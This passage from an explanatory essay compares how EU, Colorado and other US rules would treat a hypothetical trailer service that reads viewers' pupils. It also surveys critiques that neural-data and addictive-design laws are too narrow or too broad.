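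Companies can face lawsuits over designs that no statute mentions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it was an early test for many similar claims. In Florida, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI, blaming its product for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement left the legal question open. Other families and state attorneys general have since sued chatbot companies.

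### One trailer, three places

The table applies these rules to four versions of the trailer service. The last column describes a state with neither a neural data law nor a general privacy law.

| What the service does | EU | Colorado | State without such laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures an adult's pupils at home after asking | allowed with notice and a legal basis, most likely consent | allowed with a privacy notice | allowed |
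| Does the same secretly | unlawful, though probably not banned as manipulation | breaks the duty to give notice | no specific rule |
| Infers sexual orientation or illness from the readings | needs explicit consent, and platforms may not target adverts this way | needs consent | no specific rule |
| Measures students' interest in a compulsory film class | banned | not banned by the neural data law | no specific rule |

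In the EU, the service's main problem is that its sensing is secret. If Marta knew about the sensing and agreed to it, she would at worst rent a disappointing film, which falls far short of the significant harm required by the ban on manipulation. That ban might apply if the service used the same method to sell high-interest loans. From December 2027, the company that built the system would also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Consent would not make the sensing legal in a film class, because the ban on inferring students' emotions has no exception for consent.

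Colorado's neural data law, the first in the country, barely restricts the service, because the service uses pupil size to choose shots and not to identify anyone. The law could cover the readings if the service added a feature that recognised viewers by their eyes. The state's general privacy law is more restrictive. It applies to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 residents a year, and it requires consent to reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A company that collected eye data to sharpen a headset's picture would therefore probably need Marta's consent before using the data to edit trailers. But her right to opt out of targeted advertising mostly concerns data gathered on other companies' sites and apps, so it may not cover a service that uses its own readings.

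Companies still face legal limits where no specific rule applies. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, including in how companies collect and use neural data. If the service promised to use eye data only for its menus, the FTC could call that deceptive. If it said nothing, the FTC would probably have to show a substantial injury that viewers couldn't reasonably avoid, and a film rental is a weak example of such an injury. State consumer protection laws raise similar questions.

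### Too narrow

Critics of the EU's approach object to judging decisions one at a time. The DSA Observatory (2026) argues that infinite scroll, autoplay and heavy personalisation wear people down gradually, so rules aimed at individual decisions can't adequately address these features. No single swipe causes significant harm, and it would be hard to say which of 10,000 swipes a person would not otherwise have made.

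Campaigners also want companies to take more responsibility. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from the digital rights group EDRi, proposes that addictive design be presumed unfair if it uses emotional profiling. Under that rule, the trailer service would have to show that its sensing was fair. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the Commission's proposal but argues that it still leaves users with too much responsibility. An off switch, for example, helps only people who find it and want to use it, and a compulsive user may not.

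The American laws are narrow in a different way. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues, much as Magee and colleagues do, that protecting neural data alone can't protect the mind. Montana's law, for example, excludes pupil dilation. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, told KFF Health News that those in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data themselves, not to regulate the AI that uses them. So even a law that covered Marta's pupils might not restrict how the trailer changed in response, once she had agreed to the measurement.

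### Too broad

A wider definition of neural data could cover too much. Victory points out that the nervous system is involved in nearly everything the body does, so a broad definition could include typing or moving a mouse. If the law protected every keystroke as it does a brain scan, ordinary software would become unworkable.

Rules on addictive design face a similar difficulty, because every company wants people to enjoy its products. The law firm Freshfields observes that traders generally have a legitimate interest in designing products to increase demand. A regulator can't tell from viewing figures alone whether people are watching a gripping drama or a manipulative feed. In the United States, companies also argue that the Constitution protects arranging a feed as a form of speech.

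The AI Act's high-risk category is so broad that it can burden helpful products. According to the Commission, an emotion recognition app that an autistic person uses privately is a high-risk system. The user has no duties under the Act, but the developer must meet the same requirements as a company that reads shoppers' faces to sell them things. A small developer may decide that the app isn't worth the cost of complying.

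Both complaints are fair because many of these laws depend on the type of signal. A law that covers pupil measurements will include harmless uses of them, but a law that leaves them out will miss a service that uses them to steer people. A rule about how companies use signals would avoid this choice. For example, it could forbid a company to change an advert in response to someone's inferred emotions without their knowledge, whether it inferred those emotions from an eye, a heartbeat or a typed sentence. It would still allow the drowsiness alarm and the autistic user's app. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, since a regulator can find a camera by inspecting a headset but would need access to the company's software and records to learn how it uses the readings.
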